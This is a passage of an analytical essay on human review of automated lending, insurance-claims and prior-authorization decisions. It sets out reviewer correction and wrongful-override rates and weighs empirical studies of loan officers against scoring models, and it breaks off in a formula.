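# Human review of automated credit and insurance decisions: reliance, cost, and what carries over to generated text

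## How people review automated credit and claims decisions

Lenders and insurers use software to sort the applications and claims they receive. A bank's system may turn an applicant's income and debts into a credit score. An insurer's system may check a claim against the policy and recommend a payment. In many firms a person looks at that output before it takes effect: a loan officer, an underwriter (who decides which risks an insurer accepts), a claims adjuster, a nurse or a medical director. Here, a "reviewer" is anyone who sees an automated output and can accept or change it. An "override" is a reviewer's decision that differs from the recommendation.

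One common argument for human review is that reviewers have information the software lacks. Scoring systems use hard information, which a firm can record as data, such as income or repayment history. A reviewer may also have soft information, which is difficult to record, such as how credible a borrower's explanation is. The evidence on whether soft information improves decisions is uneven. Researchers have studied lending with experiments and loan records, but most of the public evidence on insurance comes from investigations, lawsuits and companies' descriptions of their own systems. These sources can show how a process works or how it failed, but seldom how often it fails.

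### A loan application in Germany

In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people. Ten of the interviewees worked for lending institutions, and the others came from organisations such as the credit bureau Schufa, the financial regulator BaFin and debt-counselling services.

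One bank adviser described a couple whose case shows most of the process. The man had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension would start in exactly ten months, and the severance pay easily covered the gap.

A couple can apply for a loan online or at a branch, where a front-desk adviser helps them enter their details correctly. The bank's system then combines an internal rating, based on income, spending and account history, with an external score, usually from Schufa. The adviser sees the result as a traffic light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, red means refusal, and yellow means the system has no clear recommendation. Managers set the rules behind the colours. According to the interviewees, these are simple if-then rules without machine learning, although some staff who use the system daily call it AI.

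A longer German report on the same research, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), describes front-desk advisers as having effectively no discretion over a clear green or red light. The screen does not show the score behind the colour by default, and advisers rarely look it up. If the light is yellow, the case goes to a risk analyst, and the adviser may add a non-binding recommendation.

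The analyst has far more discretion. Analysts see the automated rating together with everything else the bank holds on the customer, and can approve an application despite a poor rating or refuse it despite a good one. Experts told the researchers that an analyst usually makes one or two decisions a day, which leaves time to check whether the information is plausible.

The rules lead to a refusal for the retiring couple because the man has no current income. The severance payment and the pension date are hard facts, but the rating system has no place for them, which is a different problem from soft information. Their adviser cannot turn a red light green, but can identify the case as an exception, and someone more senior then reviews it. The customer can also request this review. In unusual cases, staff can start a manual process that bypasses the system. The same adviser recalled parents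 on parental leave who got a mortgage because a colleague found their situation understandable and told him to process the whole application by hand.

Staff discretion can also hurt customers. The adviser described colleagues in the credit department who turn down a sound applicant because the bank once had a default in the same industry. A financial researcher recalled a bank representative saying that his bank would refuse even a consumer loan that looked good on paper if the employee had a bad gut feeling about it. The interviews describe discretion both helping and hurting customers but give no count of either, so they are good evidence of what staff can do with the system's output but no evidence of how often staff improve on it.

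### An insurance claim in Australia

Since July 2025, the insurer Allianz has used a system named Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims for food spoiled during power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an imaginary customer, Laura in Adelaide, who loses A$250 worth of food in a 20-hour outage and files a claim online.

Seven programs, which Allianz calls agents, handle the claim. One plans the workflow and another manages data security. Three more check whether Laura's policy covers spoiled food, whether the weather records contain a matching event, and whether there are signs of fraud. A sixth calculates the payment. The last reviews the process, summarizes the others' conclusions and passes the summary to a claims professional, who makes the payment decision. Allianz says it takes under five minutes to get from filing to this final review.

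The German adviser sees a colour, while Laura's claims handler gets a written summary. How many errors the handler can catch depends on whether he or she also opens the claim documents. Software that produces new text, such as a claim summary, a credit memo or a denial letter, is called a generative model, and people may well read its output differently from a score.

Allianz states that Nemo never automates a payout decision and reports an 80% cut in processing and settlement time. These are the company's statements about its own product, and they don't include how often a handler changes the recommendation, which would be the most important figure here.

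### Which cases reach a person

In Nemo, as Allianz describes it, a person approves every case. The yellow light at German banks is an example of selective review, in which a firm sends a person only some cases, chosen by risk, uncertainty or stakes. Allianz uses selective review for pet insurance. In *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, it reports that it processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 without any human step, and that staff receive the cases in which the system is uncertain. In a third arrangement, a person acts only on appeal, after the customer objects to an automated refusal. The German red light comes close to this, since nobody with the power to reverse the refusal looks again unless the customer asks or the adviser spots an exception.

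The type of review determines which errors people can correct. If a person approves every case, someone sees every wrong output, though perhaps for only a few seconds. Under selective review, people see only the cases that the system marks as doubtful, so they miss any other wrong output, such as a mistaken approval. Appeals bring up only refusals, and only when the recipient suspects a mistake and persists, so they don't catch loans that the bank should not have made.

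Real processes combine these kinds of review. Allianz also says, in its account of its responsible use of AI, that potential rejections of the Australian food claims go to experienced handlers. So even where a person signs off on every decision, refusals may be reviewed more closely than payments.

A person can also be present for a decision without having much power over it. HIIG, the Berlin internet research institute that ran the German study, asks whether each reviewer can fully examine the prepared decision, can only make changes, or must follow criteria fixed in advance. A bank could truthfully report that a front-desk adviser handles every application made at a branch, even though the adviser would have almost nothing to decide when the light is green or red.

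### Before treatment and after it

Health insurers decide whether to pay for a treatment either beforehand, through prior authorization, or afterwards, when the provider sends in a claim. A current American programme runs both side by side, which makes them easy to compare.

WISeR is a programme of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older Americans. It began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI and other technology, together with their own clinicians, to check certain treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud (CMS, *WISeR Participant Guide*, 2026).

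A doctor or clinic can ask the company for a decision before treating a patient. The company normally answers within three days, or within two if delay could endanger the patient. An approval holds for 120 days. A clinician must review the request and confirm that the treatment does not meet Medicare's coverage criteria before the company can refuse it on that ground. CMS describes this rule as a safeguard against inappropriate refusals. The clinic can resubmit a refused request as often as it likes, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition.

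The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that, after a refused authorization, a formal appeal becomes available only once the clinic has performed the treatment anyway, submitted the claim, and had it denied by Medicare.

A clinic that skips prior authorization treats the patient and bills as usual. Medicare's regional contractor then suspends the claim, and the WISeR company asks for the medical records, which the clinic has 45 days to send. Since the patient has already been treated, a wrong refusal at this stage leads to a dispute about money, whereas wrongly refusing prior authorization can leave the patient untreated. There is then no claim and nothing to appeal, and the refused request may be the only record of the mistake.

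### Two measures of reliance

Firms can learn very little about how good a reviewer is from how often the reviewer agrees with the system, although this is the obvious measure and they can read it straight from their records.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means that reviewers follow correct outputs and depart from wrong ones. Two rates measure this. The correction rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the wrongful override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes worse.

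Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of the 50, a correction rate of 40%, but also changes 2% of the 950 correct outputs, or 19 cases, to wrong ones. That leaves 30 original errors and 19 new ones, for a total of 49, compared with 50 without review. If the reviewer instead changes 4% of the correct outputs to wrong ones, there are 38 new errors and 68 in total, so review increases the number of errors even though the reviewer corrects as many as before.

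| Reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected (of 50) | Right outputs spoiled (of 950) | Errors left | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Corrects 20, spoils 2% | 20 | 19 | 49 | 96.1% |
| Corrects 20, spoils 4% | 20 | 38 | 68 | 94.2% |
| Makes no mistakes | 50 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |

The last column shows that agreement doesn't reliably measure how good a reviewer is. A reviewer who approves everything unread and one who never makes a mistake make the same decision in 950 of 1,000 cases. The perfect reviewer's agreement rate of 95.0% falls between the rates for a reviewer who, on balance, removes one error and a reviewer who adds 18.

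In general, if the system makes *E* errors in *N* cases, the correction rate is *c* and the wrongful override rate is *w*, the number of errors after review is *E*(1 − *c*) + (*N* − *E*)*w*. Review reduces errors only when *w* is below *cE*/(*N* − *E*). In the example that limit is 20/950, about 2.1%. Put more simply, more than half of the overrides have to be right. The limit tightens as systems improve. With 10 errors in 1,000 cases and the same correction rate, it falls to 4/990, or 0.4%. (All of this counts every error as equal, whatever it costs in money.)

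The formula also shows why selective review appeals to firms: it can leave fewer errors than reviewing every case. Suppose the system flags 100 cases containing 30 of its 50 errors. The reviewer who wrongly changes 4% of correct outputs would now fix 12 errors and introduce about 3, leaving roughly 41 instead of the 68 left by reviewing every case. This assumes that the reviewer does as well on doubtful cases as on ordinary ones, but doubtful cases may be harder for people too.

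Reviewers can rely too much or too little on automated outputs. Automation bias means accepting an output that the available evidence shows to be wrong, which lowers the correction rate. Algorithm aversion means discounting an output that is better than one's own judgement, which tends to raise the wrongful override rate. Researchers need to know which outputs were wrong to distinguish either one from good judgement.

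In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A software fault had fed wrong inputs into some scores, so the researchers could compare the score that staff saw with the one they should have seen, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop those cases. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with the label, but 57% of those labeled by mistake.

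The staff told correct labels from mistaken ones to some degree, but they still followed most of the mistaken ones. The 43% they did not follow is not quite a correction rate, because a miscalculated score does not necessarily make the decision wrong. A family with a wrongly high score may still need a visit for reasons the caller gave.

A system's accuracy is also no substitute for measuring the quality of the decisions people make with it, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) argue in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They add that reviewers change with practice and may come to trust a tool too much, tire of its alerts, or learn when to doubt it. A correction rate from a reviewer's first week with a tool is therefore weak evidence about their second year. Wang and Baiocchi propose comparing people who have used a tool all along with people who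 are just receiving it at the time of the comparison, and they call the difference the habituation effect. They reviewed 274 randomized trials of such tools, of which 149 were medical and only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The 1,000-case example depends on knowing which 50 outputs were wrong. In lending, a bank can check for default only on loans that it granted, as Züger and colleagues note. It eventually finds out whether an analyst was right to approve an applicant with a poor rating, but not whether the analyst was right to refuse one with a good rating, because a rejected applicant has no repayment record with the bank. The colleagues who avoid an entire industry after one default, and the rules behind the red light, could therefore be wrong for years without any data to show it. A lender could fill the gap by granting a sample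 of the loans it would normally refuse, but it would have to bear the losses from defaults.

A loan is eventually repaid or not, but a disputed insurance claim may have no later event that shows whether the decision was right. Probably only Laura knows whether her food was really worth A$250, and it has likely been thrown away by the time the handler reads the summary. Allianz reports that its managers use dashboards to compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes. If the outcome is whatever a handler decided after reading the output, this comparison again measures how often handlers agree with the AI.

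Medical claims get a second opinion when they are resubmitted or appealed, but a reversal does not always mean that the first refusal was wrong. It is another human judgement, often based on a fuller file. When a WISeR company approves a request at the third attempt, the earlier reviewer may have erred, or the clinic may have finally attached the missing record. Uncontested refusals are even harder to assess, because some were correct and in others the clinic or the patient gave up, and the insurer's records look the same in both cases. The share of appeals that succeed is therefore not an error rate for refusals as a whole.

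## The case for giving loan officers the final say

People who want loan officers to have the final say argue that officers can add soft information to the score. For example, a supplier's credit manager may have visited a customer's warehouse or heard that the customer's biggest buyer is about to leave. *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026) reports that in 2023 a Chinese small-business lender began letting its officers overrule its AI's refusals, partly to reach clients for whom soft information may matter more.

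Supporters add that lenders want more than repayment. Developers usually train a credit model to predict one outcome, such as late payment. But a supplier may accept some late payments to win a customer who will order more.

Those who favor giving people the final say also worry about sudden changes in the economy. Models learn from past loans, and developers must wait months for the new repayment data they need to correct them. An underwriter who reads that a local factory is closing can be more careful about lending to its workers the same day.

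The same freedom lets officers act on prejudice or a hunch, so the case for giving them the final say depends on how they use their discretion in practice.

### Suppliers who could adjust the credit line

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) report the most direct test of the soft-information argument. They ran an experiment with 428 trade creditors, companies that deliver goods and let their customers pay later. The creditors all used a scoring service called Credit2B and together had close to 500,000 customers.

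Every month, the creditors upload records of what each customer owes and how late the payments are. Credit2B combines these records with financial statements, credit bureau data and other sources. A neural network, a model that learns patterns from many past cases, then predicts whether the customer will pay on time. The creditor sees a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line.

Many creditors limited how far their own staff could depart from that line, and most used the Credit2B report in their loan approval paperwork. Only 14% of creditors answered a survey before the experiment, and they rated the scores 7.2 out of 10 on average. One respondent thought the scores were excellent for well-established companies but fell short for some customers he or she had built a rapport with.

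At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the creditors an on-screen slider set to the recommended credit line, with instructions to move it up or down if they had private information about the customer. Moving the slider changed the credit report, so they could use their own judgement and still have the right paperwork. The creditors did not know they were in an experiment.

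Credit2B did not store the slider movements, so the researchers compared what each customer owed with the recommended credit line. At the start, the two differed by about 51% on average. The difference then grew by about 18 percentage points more among creditors with the slider than among those without it, which Costello and colleagues describe as an 18% larger increase. Even creditors without the slider departed a long way from the model, so the experiment shows the effect of giving people more discretion, not how their decisions compare with fully automated ones.

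Total lending did not measurably change. Creditors with the slider moved credit from some customers to others, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. They made their biggest changes for customers they thought the model had underrated, whereas much of the research on discretion is about spotting bad borrowers.

There is some evidence that creditors were using real knowledge when they departed from the model. They had written at least one personal comment about the customer for 17.9% of the loans with large departures, compared with 6.2% of those with small ones. One creditor wrote, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer."

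The researchers then followed payments and credit scores for two months. The table shows how much more these changed for creditors with the slider than for those without it. "Late" is the share of a current loan that became overdue, and "collection" is the chance that the creditor sent the debt to a collection agency. The last column uses a score from the credit bureau Experian, which does not draw on Credit2B's lending data. The estimates marked "n.s." could easily be due to chance.

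| Customers | Late (percentage points) | Collection (percentage points) | Experian score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −13.0 | −0.6 | +2.8 |
| Publicly traded | −1.3 (n.s.) | +0.6 (n.s.) | +0.4 (n.s.) |
| Private, on social media | −4.5 (n.s.) | −0.2 (n.s.) | +1.0 (n.s.) |
| Private, not on social media | −17.8 | −0.9 | +3.9 |
| Few other suppliers | −5.1 (n.s.) | −0.8 | +0.5 (n.s.) |
| Many other suppliers | +24.9 | +0.2 | −0.8 (n.s.) |

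Overall, more discretion led to better results. But when the researchers divided customers by how much public information was available about them, the gains were clear only among private firms with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. For other private firms, creditors who mostly followed the model did about as well as those with the slider. The older banking literature suggests a much larger role for soft information, since it treats small private firms in general as the natural place for relationship lending. Firms without social media made up only about 11% of the observations on private customers in the data on how far creditors departed from the model.

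Creditors also departed further from the model for new customers than for old ones, although a creditor should learn more about a customer over time. Some said they investigate new customers closely. The model also has few past transactions for a new customer, so an officer's advantage may depend more on how little data the model has than on how much the officer knows.

Creditors with the slider gave more generous credit to customers who had many other suppliers, and late payments and collections rose. Orders also rose, and the researchers estimate that the increase was 68% larger for creditors with the slider than for the others. Costello and colleagues suggest that the creditors were accepting more risk to win sales, which a model trained only on late payment would never recommend.

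That is plausible, but the researchers only had total orders for each creditor, so they could not check whether the customers who received riskier credit were the ones who ordered more. The estimate for orders is also very imprecise, with a margin of error from almost no increase to more than a tripling. The competition figures are hard to reconcile as well. Late payments fell by 13 points overall, but by only 5 points among customers with few other suppliers, and they rose by 25 points among those with many. The results for the two groups should normally average out to something close to the overall figure, so the size of the competition effect is very uncertain, even if the direction is right.

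Two months is also a short time to judge credit decisions, and the researchers did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. They used a machine-learning method to search for the customers for whom the slider made the most difference, and it found similar groups. However, the search measured how far creditors departed from the model, not whether those departures led to better outcomes. Costello also sits on an advisory board for the company that owns the scoring service. The experiment is still good evidence that discretion can improve credit decisions, because discretion was assigned at random. It is much weaker evidence about which customers benefit, and it doesn't cover a full business cycle.

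### Verified borrowers at LendingClub

A trade creditor may deal with the same customer for years. A reviewer at an online consumer lender usually has no relationship with the applicant, so any advantage the reviewer has over the model must come from another source.

In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) studied loans from 2007 to 2020 at LendingClub, a large American platform where investors funded consumer loans. They report that LendingClub randomly selects some borrowers for verification even when their applications do not require it, and that a person then reviews the algorithm's decision. They grouped borrowers with identical observable credit profiles and compared those who went through verification with those who did not.

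The verified borrowers paid higher interest rates. The reviewers' adjustments also predicted who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate. Woo and colleagues conclude that the reviewers recognized risk that the algorithm had missed.

But a higher rate could itself cause a default. On a three-year loan of $15,000, raising the rate from 12% to 14% adds about $14 to a monthly payment of $498. Few people would default over $14, but a larger increase could matter to someone with no money to spare. Safer borrowers might also turn down the more expensive loan, which would leave LendingClub with riskier borrowers. Either way, the reviewer's rate increase would predict default even if the reviewer had noticed nothing about the borrower.

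The researchers used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate these explanations. If a shortage of funds raised interest rates for reasons unrelated to individual borrowers, comparing defaults shows the effect of higher rates alone. By this test, the reviewers' adjustments mostly reflected existing risk.

The test works only if the funding shock affected defaults only through interest rates. A platform that is short of money may also approve different people, and some applicants may avoid a lender in trouble. Such changes would also affect defaults. The researchers' claim is plausible, particularly for small rate increases, but a single disruption in 2016 is not enough to establish it for 13 years of lending.

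The random selection is also open to question. ConsumerAffairs, a consumer review site, describes a LendingClub screening process that uses hundreds of data points to identify the applications that need verification, though LendingClub may also have checked some at random. *FedIncome* (2026), a paper on estimating borrowers' incomes, explains that the public loan data have only three verification categories: LendingClub confirmed the income from documents, confirmed its source but not the amount, or did not check it. These categories don't show why LendingClub chose a borrower for verification. If the screening software had flagged some verified borrowers as suspicious, matching borrowers on their credit profiles would remove that difference only if the profiles included whatever had triggered the flag.

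A post from Harvard's D3 Institute cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification dropped out by not responding. Even if LendingClub had chosen whom to verify at random, the borrowers who finished the process would not have been a random group. They may have been more honest than the rest, or in more urgent need of money.

It is also unclear how much judgement the reviewers used. According to the same post, LendingClub's staff might contact an employer's HR department to confirm that an applicant works there. Woo and colleagues argue that people and the algorithm process the same information differently, but a simpler explanation would be that the reviewers had information from phone calls and pay stubs that the algorithm lacked. If so, the study would support collecting more hard information, which a lender could also feed into its model, and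 would give little support to the officer's judgement itself.

The researchers acknowledge that caution may explain part of the increase in rates. In their model, the reviewer treats the two kinds of mistake unequally and raises some rates as a precaution. Borrowers who would have repaid anyway then pay more needlessly. These wrongful overrides can be common even when the adjustments predict default on average.

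### Car loans after the pandemic began

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) uses American car loans to test the argument about changed conditions. Lenders in this market typically let software approve or reject the clear cases and send the others to a credit analyst. The analyst doesn't see everything behind the software's recommendation, but can ask the dealer about missing facts or approve the loan on conditions, such as a larger down payment. Some lenders automate nearly everything, while Nissan's finance company still underwrites more than half of its loans by hand. On a conference poster about the same research, Khoei (2026) suggests that lenders keep human underwriters in case a shock makes the models unreliable.

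Analysts get the harder cases, so a direct comparison of automated and manual loans would be misleading. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which the chance of automated underwriting jumps, and found one at Nissan (720) and two at Volkswagen (660 and 700). Nissan customers with scores of 718 and 722 are almost equally creditworthy, but the software is more likely to handle the one with 722. If defaults also change abruptly at that point, automation is the likely cause. Khoei applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to 179,968 new-car loans and compared those made before the pandemic with those made after it began.

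Khoei found no statistically significant difference in defaults before the pandemic, which fits the finding by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams that automation's advantage is mainly among borrowers with lower scores. But the estimate is too imprecise to show that the two methods were equally good. For defaults within 36 months, the margin of error is more than 10 percentage points in either direction.

After the pandemic began, automated loans did worse relative to manual ones, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months of the loan, 9.1 within 24 months and 14.3 within 36 months. These effects are very large for a sample in which only 2.7% of borrowers defaulted within 36 months, partly because being above a threshold raised the chance of automation by less than 10 percentage points. The method attributes the whole difference in defaults at the threshold to the small group of loans that were automated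 because they were above it, so a small difference becomes a large estimated effect.

Defaults in this sample fell after the pandemic began, probably because government relief helped people keep up their payments. Before the pandemic, 1.8% of borrowers just above the thresholds and 2.5% of those just below defaulted within 24 months. Khoei's averages for the whole period imply a rate of about 0.5% for later loans. When defaults fall that far, the 0.7-point difference between the two groups has to shrink, whoever underwrites the loans. Because the software handles more of the loans above the thresholds, this can look as if automation got worse. A drop of just half a point in the difference would be enough to produce the 9.1-point estimate. Khoei controls for credit scores but assumes that they have the same relationship to default before and after the pandemic began.

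Khoei also compared whole lenders, using about 4.5 million loans. The default rate at fully automated lenders rose relative to the rate at lenders that use both methods, by 1.2 percentage points for defaults within 12 months and 2.6 for defaults within 36. The difference was largest among borrowers with low credit scores. The same problem arises here, because before the pandemic only 0.4% of loans from the fully automated lenders defaulted within 12 months, compared with 2.5% at the mixed lenders. When defaults fell across the market, the rate at the mixed lenders could fall much further. Khoei's controls for borrowers' incomes and scores may remove some of this effect, but probably not all of it.

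The loan terms provide separate evidence. After the pandemic began, automated loans became larger than manual ones and covered more of the car's value, with no detectable change in the types of borrower. Khoei infers that the analysts had become more careful, discounting credit scores inflated by government relief and expecting layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest. This explanation is reasonable, but the loan records do not contain the analysts' reasons.

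The difference in defaults had narrowed by the third year, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their models. A return to normal default rates could have had the same effect. The evidence that analysts tightened loan terms is more convincing than the evidence that they prevented as many defaults as the headline figures suggest.

If people were better at handling the shock, lenders had a reason to send them more loans, but Khoei reports that the automated share fell by just 2.6 percentage points. Existing underwriters had little spare capacity. New ones take a long time to hire and train, and even experienced recruits need to learn a lender's policies and get to know its dealers. The pandemic slowed this further, and the fully automated lenders had no underwriters to send loans to. Anyone who defends human review as protection against a crisis therefore has to justify paying for it in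 ordinary years, when it may not improve loan quality.

### Investment advice from a banker

Giving a person the final say may also change how customers respond to a recommendation. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank was advising customers on whether to invest in personal loans to other people, not deciding whether to lend to them.

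In the first stage, a machine-learning model produced investment advice, which the bank's advisers could change before it became final. They changed the kind of advice significantly, but its average quality did not fall. Yang and colleagues say this should reassure people who fear that bankers will spoil good recommendations. This result is weaker than the one for trade creditors, where discretion improved the outcome.

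In the second stage, customers visiting the bank's branches received money to invest. They made a first decision and judged the risk of each investment. The researchers then randomly assigned each customer to receive the model's advice, joint advice from the banker and the model, or the same joint advice described as coming from a human. The customers then made their final decisions.

Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, especially for riskier investments, and ended up better off as a result. Mentioning the AI alongside the banker made no significant difference, which suggests that customers did not believe a banker working with a model gave better advice than a banker alone. A separate online experiment suggested that emotional trust played a role, as people felt more comfortable with advice from a person.

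The banker's involvement was useful because it led customers to follow good advice more closely, even though it did not make the advice more accurate. But the customers were responding to the banker's presence, not the quality of the advice, so they would probably have followed bad advice more closely too.

This is hard to apply to lending, because applicants can ignore advice but not a refusal. The nearest equivalent may be a bank's suggestion to borrow less or repay over a longer period. The same trust could harm refused applicants, who may be less likely to appeal if they know a banker made the decision. The experiment did not test this, but a lender could, by telling some refused applicants that a person had reviewed their case, where that is true, and comparing appeal rates between those who were told and those who weren't.

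## The case for leaving routine loans to the model

The case for leaving routine loans to the model is that, on most loans, the officer knows nothing that the model doesn't. A reviewer with extra knowledge can improve a decision, but without it, officers are reading the same data as the model, less thoroughly, and may interpret it differently from one another. They may also earn a commission on loans that the lender would be better off not making. This argument still allows that the trade creditors in Costello and colleagues' experiment had private knowledge, since the clear gains there came from customers about whom little public information existed.

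### Two million applications for car loans

The best evidence for this view is Jansen, Nguyen and Shams's *Rise of the Machines* (2021). In 2013, a top-ten American car lender introduced software that could do an underwriter's whole job, but kept its underwriters. A random draw with even odds decided whether the software or a person handled each application. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships went through the draw and led to about 140,000 loans.

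The second number is so much smaller because lenders compete for these loans. A dealer sends the customer's application to several lenders, and those that want the loan offer terms. The borrowers in the experiment were risky. They paid about 19% interest on average, and more than a fifth defaulted.

The software was fairly simple. In their online appendix, Jansen and colleagues describe it as a regression equation that estimates the risk of default. The underwriters worked from guidelines that sort borrowers into risk tiers and set a single interest rate for each tier, so a borrower who barely qualifies for a tier pays a lower rate than their risk warrants. The experiment therefore compares an equation that can respond to small differences in risk with people working under a coarser rule, and that rule may explain some of the difference in results.

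The underwriters' loans earned a 26.4% profit on the money invested, and the machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of 10.2%. The machine's loans also defaulted less often, by 1.6 points or 6.8%, even though their interest rates were 0.44 points higher. About 40% of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers estimated the remaining payments. These estimates do not seem to explain the machine's advantage, which was still 2.5 points on the roughly 19,000 loans old enough to have run their full term.

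The machine's advantage was larger for riskier borrowers. The table shows how much more profit its loans earned, in percentage points, with borrowers divided into quarters by credit score and, separately, by debt relative to income.

| Borrowers divided by | Riskiest quarter | Second | Third | Safest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Debt relative to income | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

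Jansen and colleagues also measured each loan's complexity, meaning how far off a prediction of default was likely to be, given what the lender had on record. The machine's advantage grew with complexity too. The final version, *Rise of the Machines* (*Management Science*, 2025), reports that people and the machine performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans. Since the machine was ahead even in the safest quarters of the table, this probably applies only to loans that were simple in several respects at once.

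These results raise doubts about the usual division of labour, in which software handles the routine loans and people handle the difficult ones. On the simplest loans, a lender gains little from automation except lower labour costs. The underwriters fell furthest behind the model on complex loans, which lenders usually leave to them. Those loans were hard to predict even with a full set of data. The retiring German couple's application was difficult because the rating system had no place for the important facts, so the experiment's results can't be applied to cases like theirs.

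The underwriters also did badly on loans near a limit they had a reason to get around. If a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate, which makes a bid less likely to win. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, notes that the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed.

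The underwriters' loans clustered just below 125%. In that range, their borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than the machine's borrowers, yet the underwriters charged them less. Jansen and colleagues found that the machine's loans in that range had a 36-month default rate 8 points (38.1%) lower than the underwriters' loans and a profit 7.5 points (27.9%) higher.

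The lender assigned applications at random, but the researchers could only compare the loans that it won. An underwriter who mistakes a risky borrower for a safe one bids low and tends to win the loan, while one who makes the opposite mistake tends to lose it and never finds out. The loans the lender wins therefore include too many of its underwriters' most expensive mistakes. These mistakes cost this lender money, but the same quality of judgement might cost less at a bank that quotes a price to its own customers. Indarte would also have liked to see the characteristics of rejected applicants, to check that the random assignment had produced similar groups.

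### Replacing a person and removing a reviewer

Jansen and colleagues compared a person working alone with a machine working alone. A lender can use their results to estimate the effect of replacing its underwriters, but not the effect of removing a reviewer who checks the machine's decisions, because the experiment had no such reviewer.

Someone who is worse than the machine overall can still be a useful reviewer. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the machine makes 50 mistakes, a person working alone makes 80, and 30 cases are ones they both get wrong. The person is then right about 20 of the machine's mistakes, but wrong about 50 cases that the machine gets right. If the person overrode the machine every time they disagreed, there would be 80 mistakes. But a reviewer who overrides the machine only when fairly sure might correct 15 of the 20 and spoil 5 of the 50. That would leave 40 mistakes,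 fewer than either makes alone.

To measure this, the lender would have needed a third group of applications, in which underwriters reviewed the machine's decisions. In WardsAuto's *Human Touch Can Smudge Lending Decisions, Says Exeter Finance CEO*, the chief executive of Exeter Finance, a car lender, says he has made this comparison in around 100 studies of underwriters alone, underwriters helped by algorithms, and automation alone. He says that automation alone did best every time and that "human underwriters destroy value." His account is good evidence that some lenders believe this but poor evidence that they are right, because the studies are his own and unpublished, and his company relies on automated lending.

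The trade credit experiment came closer to testing human review, because the creditors with the slider started from a model's recommendation. Their extra discretion helped. The car loan results are still a reason for caution, because an underwriter who earns money on each contract and could override the machine would be most tempted to do so around the 125% line, where the underwriters' loans performed worst.

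### What Chinese loan officers did with the file

A loan officer's decision reflects both the recorded facts and whatever else the officer finds out. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, tried to separate the two using more than 30,000 loans that a large Chinese lender made to small businesses between 2011 and 2015.

The loans averaged 55,000 yuan, or about $8,000. Interest rates were nearly the same for everyone, so after approving a borrower, an officer mainly had to decide how much to lend. The lender had no scoring model at the time and assigned borrowers to officers at random. Liu could see all 70 recorded facts that the officers had about each borrower. The officers could also see photographs of the business, and in about half of cases they phoned the borrower or the borrower's relatives or coworkers.

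Liu trained a machine-learning model to predict repayment and used it to simulate redistributing the loans. Each month, the largest loan went to the borrower with the best predicted repayment, the next largest to the second best, and so on, but nobody got more than they had asked for. Liu estimates that this would have raised the lender's profit rate from 15.6% to 21.5%, an increase of 38%.

The loans were redistributed only in a simulation. It covers only people the officers had approved, so it can't show whether the model would have refused the right applicants. The result also depends heavily on the choice of model, since a simple linear model would have earned 13.5%, less than the officers did.

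To find out how the officers used the file, Liu trained a separate model to imitate each of 28 officers. The 70 facts become 205 variables when each category counts separately. Of these, 147 helped to predict repayment, but each officer's decisions reflected only 25 to 56. The officers also tended to add up the facts one by one and miss how they combine, for example when a degree matters more in one industry than in another. The gap may be exaggerated, because each model learned from only one officer's loans and could have missed facts that the officer used occasionally. Stronger evidence that the officers used the file poorly is that the borrowers they ranked highest were no more profitable than those they ranked lowest.

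Part of the problem was that the officers overreacted to alarming accounting figures, such as a large drop in cash flow. Liu counted a figure as alarming if it was among the worst 5% in the data. These figures are a real warning sign, since 28.1% of the borrowers who defaulted had at least one, compared with 15.8% of those who did not default. But the officers gave them too much weight and lent these borrowers too little. They were 28% more likely to rank such a borrower very differently from the model. Officers with more experience did no better, and possibly worse.

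The same alarming figures also led the officers to find out more. Liu treats the part of an officer's decision that the imitation model can't predict as soft information, and this part helped predict which loans would be profitable. For borrowers with an alarming figure, it varied 40% more and was a better guide to repayment. Officers also spent 13% more time on these borrowers.

Liu explains this with a small model. Let an accounting figure *x* equal the borrower's true quality plus random noise with variance *σ*², on a scale where quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best estimate of quality is then *x*/(1 + *σ*²). The officer does not know how noisy the figure is, but can find out at a cost *C*, such as the time it takes to phone the borrower. The call is worth making if

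*x*² > *C* / Var(1/(1 + *σ*²)).

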